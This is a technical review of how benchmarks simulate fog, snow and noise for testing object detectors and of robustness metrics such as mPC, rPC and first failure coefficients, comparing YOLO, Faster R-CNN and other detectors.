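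Guessing a pixel's distance from how far it is from the image centre is reasonable for a view down a straight road, but in a portrait of a dog it puts the thickest fog on the nearest object. The formula also fails for large images. In a 4:3 photo 1,600 pixels wide, the calculated distance at the corners is zero. In larger 4:3 photos it is negative, so t is greater than 1 and the "fog" increases contrast there. D-YOLO also derives its distances from how far a pixel is from the centre.

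*CD-COCO* (2023), a distorted version of COCO, takes yet another route, with photographs of real artificial fog against a black background. It scales each fog photo by estimated depth, because an even layer looked unrealistic, and blends it with the scene:

I = 1 − (1 − J)(1 − κH),

where H is the brightness of the fog photo and κ grows with depth, up to 0.95. The paper rejects mathematical fog models as unusable for this purpose. But multiplying out the brackets gives J(1 − κH) + κH, which is the scattering equation with white airlight and a transmission of 1 − κH. The real novelty is the patchiness that the photographs supply.

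### Fractal fog in ImageNet-C

The standard corruption benchmarks simulate fog without using depth. The ImageNet-C program first draws a random cloud texture with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between existing ones. Each new point gets the average of its four neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. The resulting texture, F, is scaled so that its darkest point is 0 and its brightest is 1.

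In the copy of the code in yamle, the program then adds cF to the photo and multiplies everything by m/(m + c), where c is the strength and m is the highest value in the photo. For a photo that contains pure white, m is 1 and the result is

I = J/(1 + c) + F × c/(1 + c).

This is the scattering equation with t = 1/(1 + c) for every pixel and the random texture in place of the airlight. The table's last column gives the distance at which the β = 0.02 fog of Foggy Cityscapes has the same transmission.

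| Severity | Strength c | Transmission, whole image | Equivalent distance at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 46 m |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 55 m |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 63 m |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 63 m |
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 69 m |

Even severity 1 therefore reduces the contrast of a dog at the photographer's feet as much as fairly dense fog would if the dog were 46 m away. Yet even at severity 5, a distant car that real fog would hide completely keeps a quarter of its contrast. The five levels are also closer together than their numbering suggests. Severities 3 and 4 remove exactly the same contrast and differ only in texture. With each finer grid, the random offsets shrink to a quarter of their size at severity 1 but only to about half at severity 5, so the fog at severity 5 has more small-scale structure.

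Unlike real daytime fog, the texture can also darken parts of the photo. At severity 1, a pixel with a value of 60 becomes 24 where the texture is black and 177 where it is white. The effect is stronger on dark photos. If the brightest value in a photo is 0.5 instead of 1, the transmission at severity 1 drops from 0.40 to 0.25, the same as at severity 5 for a photo whose brightest value is 1.

Kar and colleagues criticise the older benchmark for applying corruptions evenly across the picture, which they consider unlikely in the real world. Their fog gets denser with distance. They set its strength so that, averaged over many photos, each level matches the old fog in structural similarity, a measure of how much of an image's local structure survives. The two fogs therefore degrade images about equally overall, but in different places. If a detector does better on one than the other at the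 same level, the difference is probably due to where the fog is densest, for example because small distant objects vanish while large near ones stay clear.

### Snow in ImageNet-C

Snow requires falling flakes as well as a change in the scene's overall appearance. The ImageNet-C program makes both from random numbers:

1. It draws one random number for each pixel from a normal distribution.
2. It cuts out the middle of this random image and enlarges it to full size, which turns single pixels into blobs.
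3. It sets every value below a threshold to zero. The blobs that remain are the flakes.
4. It smears all flakes along one randomly chosen direction, imitating their movement while the shutter is open.
5. It whitens the photo by mixing it with a much paler grey version of itself.
6. It adds the flakes to the whitened photo, then adds them a second time after turning the flake layer upside down, and clips the result.

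| Severity | Random numbers above the threshold | Enlargement | Blur σ in pixels | Weight of the original photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16% | 2 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12% | 4 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16% | 4.5 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.5 | 12 | 0.55 |

The percentages apply before the enlargement, which smooths the random numbers and leaves fewer of them above the threshold. A higher severity doesn't always mean bigger or more numerous flakes. At severity 5 the flakes are smaller than at severities 3 and 4, but the program smears them more and whitens the scene further.

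Step 5 whitens the picture by mixing each grey value x with a paler version, 1.5x + 0.5. At severity 5, the program adds 55% of x to 45% of the paler value, which gives 1.225x + 0.225. A medium grey of 0.4 becomes 0.715, and anything above 0.63 becomes pure white before any flakes are added. A light-grey car in front of a bright sky therefore disappears completely. Dark objects gain a little contrast until flakes cover them. Snow thus erases detail in bright areas and adds false streaks over the rest, whereas the same benchmark's fog weakens every edge in the picture by the same factor.

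Because the program adds the flakes' brightness to the photo instead of laying the flakes over it, they can only brighten the image. A real flake blocks the light behind it and can look dark against a bright sky. The program also doesn't account for distance, so a flake never passes behind a car, and no snow is added to the ground.

### Snow from a snowfall rate

Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2019), in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, start from the weather instead. Their main input is the snowfall rate R in millimetres of water per hour. In ordinary snowfall, they calculate the mass of snow in the air as 0.47R grams per cubic metre, and dividing by the mass of an average flake gives the number of flakes. (The paper gives that mass as 0.2 g, which would melt into a drop 7 mm across. Presumably it should be milligrams. At 2 mm per hour, this would mean 4,700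 flakes per cubic metre.)

Flake sizes follow an exponential distribution based on measurements of real snow. Small flakes are the most common, and the average diameter grows with the snowfall rate R to the power 0.45, so four times the snowfall makes the average flake nearly twice as wide.

The program rebuilds the photo as a three-dimensional scene by placing every pixel at its measured distance. It then scatters snowflakes through the space in front of the camera. Near flakes look larger than far ones, and cars hide the flakes behind them. The flakes are flat crystals in light snow and thicker clumps in heavy snow.

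To simulate motion blur, the program divides the exposure time (1/60 of a second by default) into 30 moments. It moves every flake between them according to wind, gravity and the speed of the car, then averages the 30 pictures. At 50 km/h, the car gets about 23 cm closer to a flake during the exposure. Flakes near the edge of the picture therefore become long streaks that point away from the centre, while flakes straight ahead stay almost round. The ImageNet-C program gives all streaks the same direction.

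The simulator also models fog in more detail, calculating a separate β for red, green and blue light from the size and number of the droplets. The fog still depends on the depth map, and von Bernuth and colleagues found that tiny errors in the map left conspicuous bright or dark spots in the fog.

The researchers compared their simulated snow by eye with their own winter photographs and saw a close resemblance. They couldn't do the same for fog because they couldn't find a clear and a foggy photo with matching light. When they combined snow and fog and increased both, the average precision of a driving detector fell from 70.5% to 3.7%, mostly because of the fog. This shows that the simulated weather is hard for the detector, but not whether real weather of the same strength would be equally hard.

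### Adjusted and AI-generated snow

Most detection researchers have kept using simpler overlays, with adjustments. In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024) generated driving scenes in bad weather with Midjourney, a text-to-image program. They found it hard to control how visible the snowflakes and raindrops were, so they added them afterwards, using the *imagecorruptions* library for snowflakes and a separate model for raindrops. They kept the library's fog unchanged but gave its snow layer an alpha channel to set its opacity.

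According to the supplement to *Time to Shine*, the opacity is 0.9 at all five levels. The flakes are also smaller and sharper than in ImageNet-C, with enlargement from 1.4 to 3.2 instead of 2 to 4.5, and a constant blur σ of 2 pixels instead of 4 to 12. Raising the blur to 14 makes the same layer simulate rain. Rothmeier and colleagues chose these values to resemble real weather, so their "snow, level 3" differs from snow at severity 3 on COCO-C, even though both come from the same library.

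Gupta and colleagues built a similar flake layer but made its opacity depend on the brightness of the scene. In daylight, flakes stand out against dark backgrounds and fade in front of bright ones, and at night they show up mainly near lamps. The team also added fog, since distant snowfall looks like mist. After adding weather to 1,500 photos, they checked the labels by hand and kept about 1,000 photos for each type of weather and each method. The assumption that labels stay valid apparently needs checking when the added weather is strong.

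An image-editing network can put snow on the ground and on roofs, which no flake layer does. Duong and colleagues instruct such a network to turn a photo into a cold winter day with snow on the ground. They then add three layers of flakes:

| Layer | Number of flakes | Radius in pixels | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 1,500–3,000 | 1–2 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 500–1,000 | 2–4 | 0.50 |
| Near | 100–300 | 4–6 | 0.65 |

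Light and heavy snow use the same flake settings and differ only in the instructions to the editing network and how strictly it follows them. "Heavy" snow therefore makes the scene look more wintry without adding more snow to the air. Unlike a formula, an editing network can also move a worker or redraw an excavator, which would make the original bounding boxes wrong.

### When the generator decides the result

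An older experiment shows how far a conclusion about weather can depend on the program that made it. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, tested YOLOv3 on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes, with three strengths of snow and fog. The scores are mAP on a scale of 0 to 1:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
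| Snow | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.595 |
| Fog | 0.793 | 0.391 | 0.165 |

Fog appears far more dangerous than snow in Khandal and Vidyarthi's results, but they attribute the difference to how they made the two effects. Their snow consisted of randomly chosen pixels turned white, which is the "salt" half of salt-and-pepper noise. Their fog was an even blur over the whole picture, which is almost the opposite of the scattering model. If the car and the wall have a contrast of 60 levels, scattering fog reduces it to 22 levels at 50 m but leaves the edge sharp, while blur keeps the 60 levels but spreads the change over many pixels. A detector could cope well with one and badly with the other. Khandal and Vidyarthi suggest that blur hurts detection because it alters edges.

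Low and medium snow give identical scores to three decimal places in all eight object classes. If the medium setting had whitened more pixels, at least one score should have changed slightly, so the two sets of images were probably the same. The detector also scored a perfect 1.0 on cars at both settings. It had trained on all 7,481 labelled images in KITTI, so it had probably seen the test photos before. The experiment is decent evidence that this detector tolerated scattered white pixels better than blur, but it can't be used to rank snow and fog.

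## How is the average loss under perturbation measured?

Testing a detector on COCO-C gives 75 corrupted scores, one for each corruption at each severity. The average perturbation loss condenses them into the number of AP points that the detector loses on average:

L = P − (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c,s)

Here P is the score on clean images, P(c,s) is the score under corruption c at severity s, and N_c and N_s are the numbers of corruptions and severities. Suppose a detector scores 40 on clean images, 34 and 26 under two severities of noise, and 30 and 22 under two severities of fog. Its scores under corruption average 28, so L is 12 points.

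No standard measure bears the name "average perturbation loss", so a study that uses the term has to give its formula. *OD-VIRAT* averages the loss over four corruptions and describes it simply as a reduction in performance. The measures with established names are the two that Michaelis and colleagues defined for COCO-C, mean performance under corruption and relative performance under corruption:

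mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P

In the example, mPC is 28 and rPC is 28/40, or 70%. Anyone who knows the clean score and one of the three measures can work out the other two:

- L = P − mPC = P × (1 − rPC)
- mPC = P − L = P × rPC
- rPC = mPC / P = 1 − L / P

The conversions are valid only if every number comes from the same test. For example, subtracting a six-corruption mPC from a clean score in another paper gives a meaningless loss.

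The same ratio appears under other names. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that accept free-text class names, defines "relative robustness" as clean accuracy minus the drop, divided by clean accuracy. This equals rPC for a single test. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of drone detectors for search and rescue, instead reports the relative drop, which is 1 − rPC.

The same name can also cover different tests. *WiSE-OD* reports an "mPC" at severity 5 for one infrared dataset and at severity 2 for another, without averaging over severities. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) applies mPC and rPC to models that estimate one physical quantity from several sensors. It averages errors instead of scores, so higher values are worse and an rPC of 1 means no degradation.

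### What a single number hides

Four detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO-C show why none of these measures is enough alone. (The losses follow from the published scores.)

| Detector | Clean AP | mPC | Loss L | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
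| Faster R-CNN, stylized images only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 66% |

RetinaNet and Hybrid Task Cascade lose almost exactly the same number of points, but this is half of RetinaNet's score and only about a third of Hybrid Task Cascade's, because Hybrid Task Cascade started 15 points higher.

Whether Hybrid Task Cascade is more robust than RetinaNet depends on the measure. It is more robust by rPC, and the two are level by L. RetinaNet is ahead if we treat the distance from a perfect 100 as the error and compare its relative increase. Corruption raises RetinaNet's error from 64.4 to 82.2, a factor of 1.28, and Hybrid Task Cascade's from 49.4 to 67.3, a factor of 1.36. I don't think any of these is the one correct definition of robustness, but Hybrid Task Cascade clearly finds objects better on both clean and corrupted images.

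The last row shows more clearly how a small loss can mislead. This Faster R-CNN was trained only on stylized images, which are photographs repainted with the textures of random paintings. It loses 7.4 points, less than half as much as the standard version, and has the highest rPC in the table. But it scores only 14.1 on corrupted images, compared with 18.2 for the standard version. Its loss is small mainly because its clean score is so low, just as a detector that never found anything would have a loss of zero.

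The mPC avoids this problem because it measures performance on the corrupted images directly. However, it can't separate robustness from general detection ability. Hybrid Task Cascade scores 14.9 points higher than RetinaNet on corrupted images, but it also scores 15.0 points higher on clean ones.

Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, but studies need to report both clean AP and mPC, since L and rPC can be calculated from them. If a study reports only "a loss of 7.4 points" or "66% of performance retained", readers can't tell which detector to use in fog.

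### What goes into the average

Even the full set of averages can hide a complete failure on one corruption. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested the detector YOLOv11 on drone images of people, using nine corruptions at three severities. Its recall was 0.891 on clean images. At the strongest severity, its recall was 0.855 under rain and exactly zero in low light. The mean over all nine corruptions at that severity works out at 0.36. A search team that saw only this mean would not know that the detector missed everyone in low light at that severity.

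Similar corruptions can also give one kind of robustness too much weight in the average. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, say that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with robustness to the other. Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise are likely candidates. If they do overlap, half the weight in an average over the six corruptions goes to nearly the same kind of robustness.

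Corruptions that cause large losses also have more room to move the average. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich compensate by dividing a classifier's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E(c,s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c,s)

E is the error rate. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors, so that it measures only the increase in error caused by corruption. The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its relative score is slightly worse. COCO-C has no such adjustment, so every corruption counts equally in AP points, whether it is easy or hard.

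### The share of the gap closed

Fine-tuning on corrupted images adds a second detector to the comparison. The natural question is how much of the original loss the fine-tuning recovered:

share of the gap closed = (mPC after − mPC before) / L before

The share is 0% if fine-tuning leaves AP on corrupted images unchanged, and negative if AP falls. It is 100% if the fine-tuned detector does as well on corrupted images as the standard detector did on clean images.

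In an invented example, a detector has a clean AP of 40. Fine-tuning it on a mixture of clean images, images with Gaussian noise and images with fog lowers its clean AP to 37. Each score on corrupted images is an average over severities.

| Corruption | In fine-tuning? | AP before | AP after | Loss before | Rise | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | yes | 20 | 33 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
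| Fog | yes | 28 | 33 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Poisson noise | no | 22 | 30 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | no | 18 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Haze | no | 30 | 32 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Snow | no | 14 | 13 | 26 | −1 | −4% |
| **All six** | | 22 | 27 | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| **Four unseen** | | 21 | 24 | 19 | 3 | 16% |

Fine-tuning closed 28% of the gap over all six corruptions. Over the four unseen ones it closed only 16%, and most of that came from Poisson noise, which resembles the Gaussian noise in the training mixture. Over the other three unseen corruptions it closed 7%. The reported result of this experiment could therefore be 65%, 28%, 16% or 7%, depending on which corruptions are included.

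The fall in clean AP can make the result look better still. The average loss was 40 − 22 = 18 points before fine-tuning and is 37 − 27 = 10 points afterwards. It seems natural to say that fine-tuning removed 8 of the 18 points, or 44%. But corrupted AP rose by only 5 points. The other 3 came from the detector getting worse on clean images:

fall in L = rise in mPC + fall in clean AP

For the unseen corruptions, the loss shrinks from 19 to 13 points, a 32% reduction, which is double the true share of 16%. This is why the formula divides only the rise in corrupted AP by the original loss. It doesn't count the harm to clean performance, so the clean scores before and after have to be reported with it.

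The two calculations give very different results for the stylized detector. Its loss is 59% smaller than the standard Faster R-CNN's, but its share of the gap closed is (14.1 − 18.2) / 18.1, or −23%. Michaelis and colleagues also trained a version on both ordinary and stylized images, which scored 34.6 on clean images and 20.4 on corrupted ones. Its loss is 22% smaller than the standard detector's, and its share of the gap closed is 12%.

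A share is unreliable when the original loss is small. If haze lowers a detector's AP by only 1 point, a chance improvement of half a point closes "50% of the gap". The last two rows of the table therefore average the AP scores first and divide once, which is safer. Averaging the six percentages would give 30% instead of 28%. That difference is harmless here, but one haze row with a tiny loss could dominate such an average.

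### Failure points

An average over fixed severities gives no indication of how much fog a detector can take before it fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure this directly. They add an effect to an image at strengths from 0 to 1 and look for the lowest strength at which the detector's answer changes. This is the first failure coefficient:

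FFC(x) = min { i : M(x) and M(φ(x, i)) disagree }

M is the detector, x is the original image, and φ(x, i) is that image with the effect applied at strength i. Two detections agree if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of the first failure coefficient over all test images, and higher values are better.

Pettersen and Zhu raised the strength in steps of 2.5% on 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They used seven weather and lighting effects. These are the results for fog and snow, with the standard deviation between images in brackets:

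| Detector | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.37 (0.18) |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.15 (0.18) |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.19 (0.23) |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.20) |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest treating Faster R-CNN's 0.70 as a limit above which its detections in fog become dangerous to rely on. That limit is too high, because 0.70 is an average and many images fail earlier. If the failure points followed a normal distribution, half of the images would fail before 0.70 and about one in six before 0.52. They note that a safe limit may have to take the standard deviation into account. A low percentile of the failure points would be a better choice.

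The coefficient also compares the detector's output with its own output on the clean image, not with the ground truth, so a detector that consistently mistakes a bus for a lorry can get a perfect score. In the experiment, only the best-recognised object in each image counted, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in a street without "failing", as long as it still recognised the nearest car.

The strength scale is another problem. Pettersen and Zhu haven't matched it to visibility in metres or snowfall per hour, so a car could not yet measure a strength of 0.70. Under snow, all the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first step, then gradually recovered as the strength increased. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the program that draws the snow. A first-failure measure is especially vulnerable to such a drop because it doesn't count anything after the first wrong answer.

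### Worst cases, variation and fixed thresholds

A worst-case score uses the minimum instead of the average. For a detector, the simplest version is the lowest AP under any corruption. In the invented example, this score falls from 14 to 13 because AP under snow drops slightly, while the average rises by 5 points.

Brandt and colleagues use a more elaborate version for their sensor models, finding the lowest severity at which any single fault makes a model no better than always guessing the training average. They take the minimum because an average would hide the one combination they are looking for. Every model they tested reached that point under at least one fault. The weakness of any such score is that it depends entirely on the harshest test in the set. If one study includes low light and another doesn't, their worst cases have little in common.

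Wen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *RoHOI*, a benchmark for detecting what people are doing with objects, penalise variation across severities. Their Composite Robustness Index multiplies two factors for each corruption and averages the results:

(mean AP under the corruption / clean AP) × 1 / (log(1 + σ) + 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of AP across severities. The aim is to reward stable detectors, but the formula can reward the wrong one. Take two detectors with a clean AP of 40. One scores 30 at all five severities of a corruption. The other scores 39, 37, 35, 33 and 31, so it is better at every severity. With natural logarithms, the first gets 0.75 and the second only 0.37. The penalty also depends on units, since σ is a hundred times smaller if AP runs from 0 to 1. A plain list of the five scores is more informative.

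AP can understate the damage to a working system, which uses a fixed confidence threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore chose each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it for all corrupted ones. In the mildest low-light test on one of their datasets, the detector RT-DETR kept 45% of its clean AP50 but only 29% of its clean recall. Recall does not count false alarms, however. Under strong glare from water, Faster R-CNN still found 63% of the people, but its false detections rose from 33 to 655.

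### Why equal severities aren't equally difficult

Any average over severities assumes that the severity levels are meaningful. Becker and colleagues examined this assumption in the study that introduced COCO-Degradation. The collection contains 59 image-damaging operations from three sources, each applied to COCO's validation images at five levels. Their taxonomy classifies each operation by where the damage arises (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transmission) and by how it looks, such as noise or blur. For example, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software look similar, but they have different causes and get stronger in different ways.

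The taxonomy doesn't make the levels comparable, so Becker and colleagues also measured how much each level changes the images. They used three measures:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −20 log₁₀(RMS error) for pixel values between 0 and 1. Doubling the error lowers it by 6 dB.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical images and falls as local structure is lost.
- LPIPS compares the responses of a neural network to the two images, as an estimate of how different they look to people. Higher values mean a bigger difference.

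These are some of the results for the ImageNet-C corruptions:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Impulse noise, PSNR (dB) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Snow, PSNR (dB) | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Fog, PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian noise, LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
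| Fog, LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |

The noise figures fit the formulas once clipping is taken into account. At severity 1, Gaussian noise has a σ of 0.08, which gives a PSNR of 21.9 dB before clipping. At severity 5, the formula gives 8.4 dB, but the measured value is 10.6 dB because clipping removes part of the error.

From severity 1 to 5, image quality falls by nearly 12 dB under Gaussian noise but by only 2 dB under fog. A detector's average score over the five severities therefore covers mild to extreme corruption for noise, but is close to a score at a single strength for fog. Image quality under snow barely changes between severities 2 and 3.

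There isn't even a clear answer to whether fog or noise is stronger. By PSNR, the mildest fog falls between Gaussian noise at severities 3 and 4. By LPIPS, the strongest fog is milder than Gaussian noise at severity 2. (SSIM sides with PSNR, but it rates even the strongest Gaussian noise at 0.93, which seems implausibly high for an image so badly damaged.)

Programs differ in the strength of the noise they add, as they do for Gaussian blur. In the library from research on perceived image quality, white noise at level 5 has a PSNR of 20.5 dB, so it is milder than Gaussian noise at severity 2 in ImageNet-C. The same library's "impulse noise" measured 50 dB at all five levels, the value Becker and colleagues give for images with practically no change, so a detector tested on it would show virtually no loss in performance.

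Becker and colleagues warn against treating corruptions as equally hard because they have the same PSNR or SSIM, and call their measurements "descriptive rather than predictive". Michaelis and colleagues had already compared the size of each corruption with the performance of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-C. Larger pixel errors went with slightly *better* retained performance, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness change every pixel but leave shapes intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but greatly reduces performance. SSIM was little better as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction.

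Vinaykumar and Kamasani test this more directly with two kinds of haze, grey smoke and brown dust. At the strongest severity, the images have almost the same contrast (0.048 and 0.049) and the hazes let through similar amounts of light, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. The dust simulation also differs from the smoke in colour, texture and grain, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

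The same difficulty arises even when severity levels are calibrated deliberately. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* set the levels of six new corruptions by PSNR and SSIM before testing any classifier, but severity 5 was still often harsher for the new types than for the standard ones. Even within one corruption, a higher level doesn't always do more harm. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, glass blur did the most harm at the lowest of three settings and the least at the highest.

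## How much accuracy does a standard detector lose, and why do some corruptions cost more?

When Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN in 2019, it lost between 40% and 67% of its score, depending on the photographs. They trained one copy of the detector for each dataset and averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities:

| Test images | Score used | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Loss | Share kept (rPC) |
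|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60% |
| COCO-C | AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33% |

The COCO and Cityscapes detectors start from almost the same clean AP and are measured with the same kind of score, but under corruption the detector keeps half of its AP on COCO and only a third on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in the street scenes as an explanation for the larger loss.

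The PASCAL result probably looks better partly because AP50 is a looser score. *OD-VIRAT*, the surveillance benchmark, reports both scores for the same detectors. One version of RetinaNet keeps 63% of its strict AP under corruption but 75% of its AP50. AP50 doesn't always drop less, though. The largest YOLOX model, from another branch of the YOLO family, keeps 78% of its AP and 71% of its AP50.

### Detectors since 2019

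In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that warns when an image is too degraded for a detector to be trusted. As background, they measured how well four current detectors perform on COCO images with the 2019 corruptions. They tested three medium-sized YOLO models (versions 9, 10 and 11) and RT-DETR, a fast detector based on a transformer, a type of network that can exchange information across the whole image.

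Each image received only one corruption, which stayed the same at all five severities. This takes far fewer images than the full COCO-C test, which applies every corruption to every image. But the score isn't an mPC, because the scoring program ranks the boxes from all corruptions in a single list instead of calculating a separate AP for each. The AP of all four detectors fell steadily as severity rose, and their curves had similar shapes. The size of YOLOv10's drop varied widely between corruption types.

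The same researchers also tested YOLOv10 on 24 distortions from research on perceived image quality, which generally did less harm than the robustness corruptions. In their view, this is because those corruptions are meant to destroy the structure of objects, whereas the quality distortions imitate plausible defects that often leave it intact.

*OD-VIRAT* gives exact figures for five families of detectors. The images come from fixed cameras high above streets and car parks. The corrupted score is an average over Gaussian noise, snow, motion blur and elastic transform:

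| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-Nano | 31.2 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 50% |
| YOLOX-Small | 41.1 | 22.5 | 18.6 | 55% |
| YOLOX-Large | 52.9 | 41.1 | 11.8 | 78% |
| RTMDet-Large | 59.2 | 47.0 | 12.2 | 79% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 53.3 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 64% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 44.8 | 26.0 | 63% |
| Deformable DETR, ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 33.0 | 54% |
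| Deformable DETR, two-stage, ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 26.0 | 65% |

The plain Deformable DETR beats RTMDet-Large by 12.4 points on clean images but trails it by 8.4 on corrupted ones. Choosing between them on clean AP alone would therefore mean picking the worse detector for snow, noise and blur. Part of every loss in this table is an artefact of the elastic transform's misplaced boxes.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user names in text, also lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Robust Onion* compares six families of them on COCO under pixelation, motion blur and simulated turbulence (the shimmer of hot air). GLIP-T and the large version of YOLO-World have almost the same clean AP, 46.6 and 45.4. Pixelation reduces GLIP-T to 26.2 and YOLO-World to 10.1. Under motion blur they are close again, at 29.6 and 27.4. In a separate test on captioned photographs, rewriting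 the captions to mention low resolution barely helped GLIP.

Newer versions within a family aren't necessarily more robust. Pettersen and Zhu measured how strong an effect must be before it changes a detector's output. On average, the threshold was 43.0% of full strength for YOLOv5s and 43.5% for YOLOv11s. The newer model had a higher threshold for five of the seven effects and a lower one for snow and shadow.

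### Losses for the six corruptions

Separate numbers for the six noise and weather corruptions are surprisingly scarce. In this table, "missing" marks a corruption whose effect on AP the studies above show in a chart, include in an average or don't test:

| Corruption | Separate AP loss | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | missing | Part of the *OD-VIRAT* average |
| Poisson noise | missing | Part of the COCO-C average, as shot noise |
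| Salt-and-pepper noise | missing | The similar impulse noise does drastic harm on PASCAL-C |
| Snow | missing | Four detectors first fail at 13–37% of full strength |
| Haze | missing | Not in COCO-C; a drone detector found 39% of people in thick grey smoke |
| Fog | 6.2, 11.3 and 17.7 points | Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes |

The three fog losses are for visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. Michaelis and colleagues used the same Faster R-CNN that they tested on Cityscapes-C. It loses 17.7 points in the densest of the three fogs, less than its average loss of 24.2 points over the 15 standard corruptions. So at these densities, fog that follows the scattering model is a milder test than the benchmark average.

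The snow figures come from Pettersen and Zhu, whose strength settings don't correspond to real amounts of snow. The haze figure is recall, not AP, and the same detector did far worse in brown dust.

### Is YOLO or Faster R-CNN sturdier?

*Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues, 2024) concludes that YOLO models are more robust than Faster R-CNN. Pettersen and Zhu find the opposite. In their tests, Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of full corruption strength on average, compared with about 43% for two YOLO models.

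The aerial study uses photographs of aircraft taken from other aircraft. Arsenos and colleagues trained eight detectors on the clean images and tested them with seven corruptions, including fog, rain, low light and sensor noise, each at four severities. They chose severities that kept the often tiny aircraft visible.

| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
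| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 11.1 | 83% |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 73% |
| YOLOX | 69.3 | 43.8 | 25.5 | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 29.7 | 23.2 | 56% |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 56% |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 35.7 | 28.1 | 56% |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 35.9 | 30.3 | 54% |
| DETR | 58.7 | 26.1 | 32.6 | 44% |

The three YOLO models have the highest corrupted AP and keep the largest shares of their clean AP. They are one-stage detectors, meaning they predict boxes and classes in a single pass, but this design does not explain their advantage. RetinaNet is also a one-stage detector, and it keeps the same share as Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The two also tie on COCO-C, where they have the same backbone and both keep 50%.

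In the other study, Faster R-CNN leads YOLOv11s by an average of 28 points over seven effects, and the choice of corruptions explains much of that lead. Brightening alone accounts for 11 of those points, and shadow and sun flare together account for another 9. The aerial benchmark includes none of these three. Fog, which both studies include, accounts for only about 1 point. But Faster R-CNN also leads in fog, rain and snow, so a different set of effects would shrink its lead without reversing it.

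The metric matters more, because Pettersen and Zhu's measure depends only on the best-recognised object in each image, which will often be large and close. AP also counts the small, distant objects that the aerial test focuses on.

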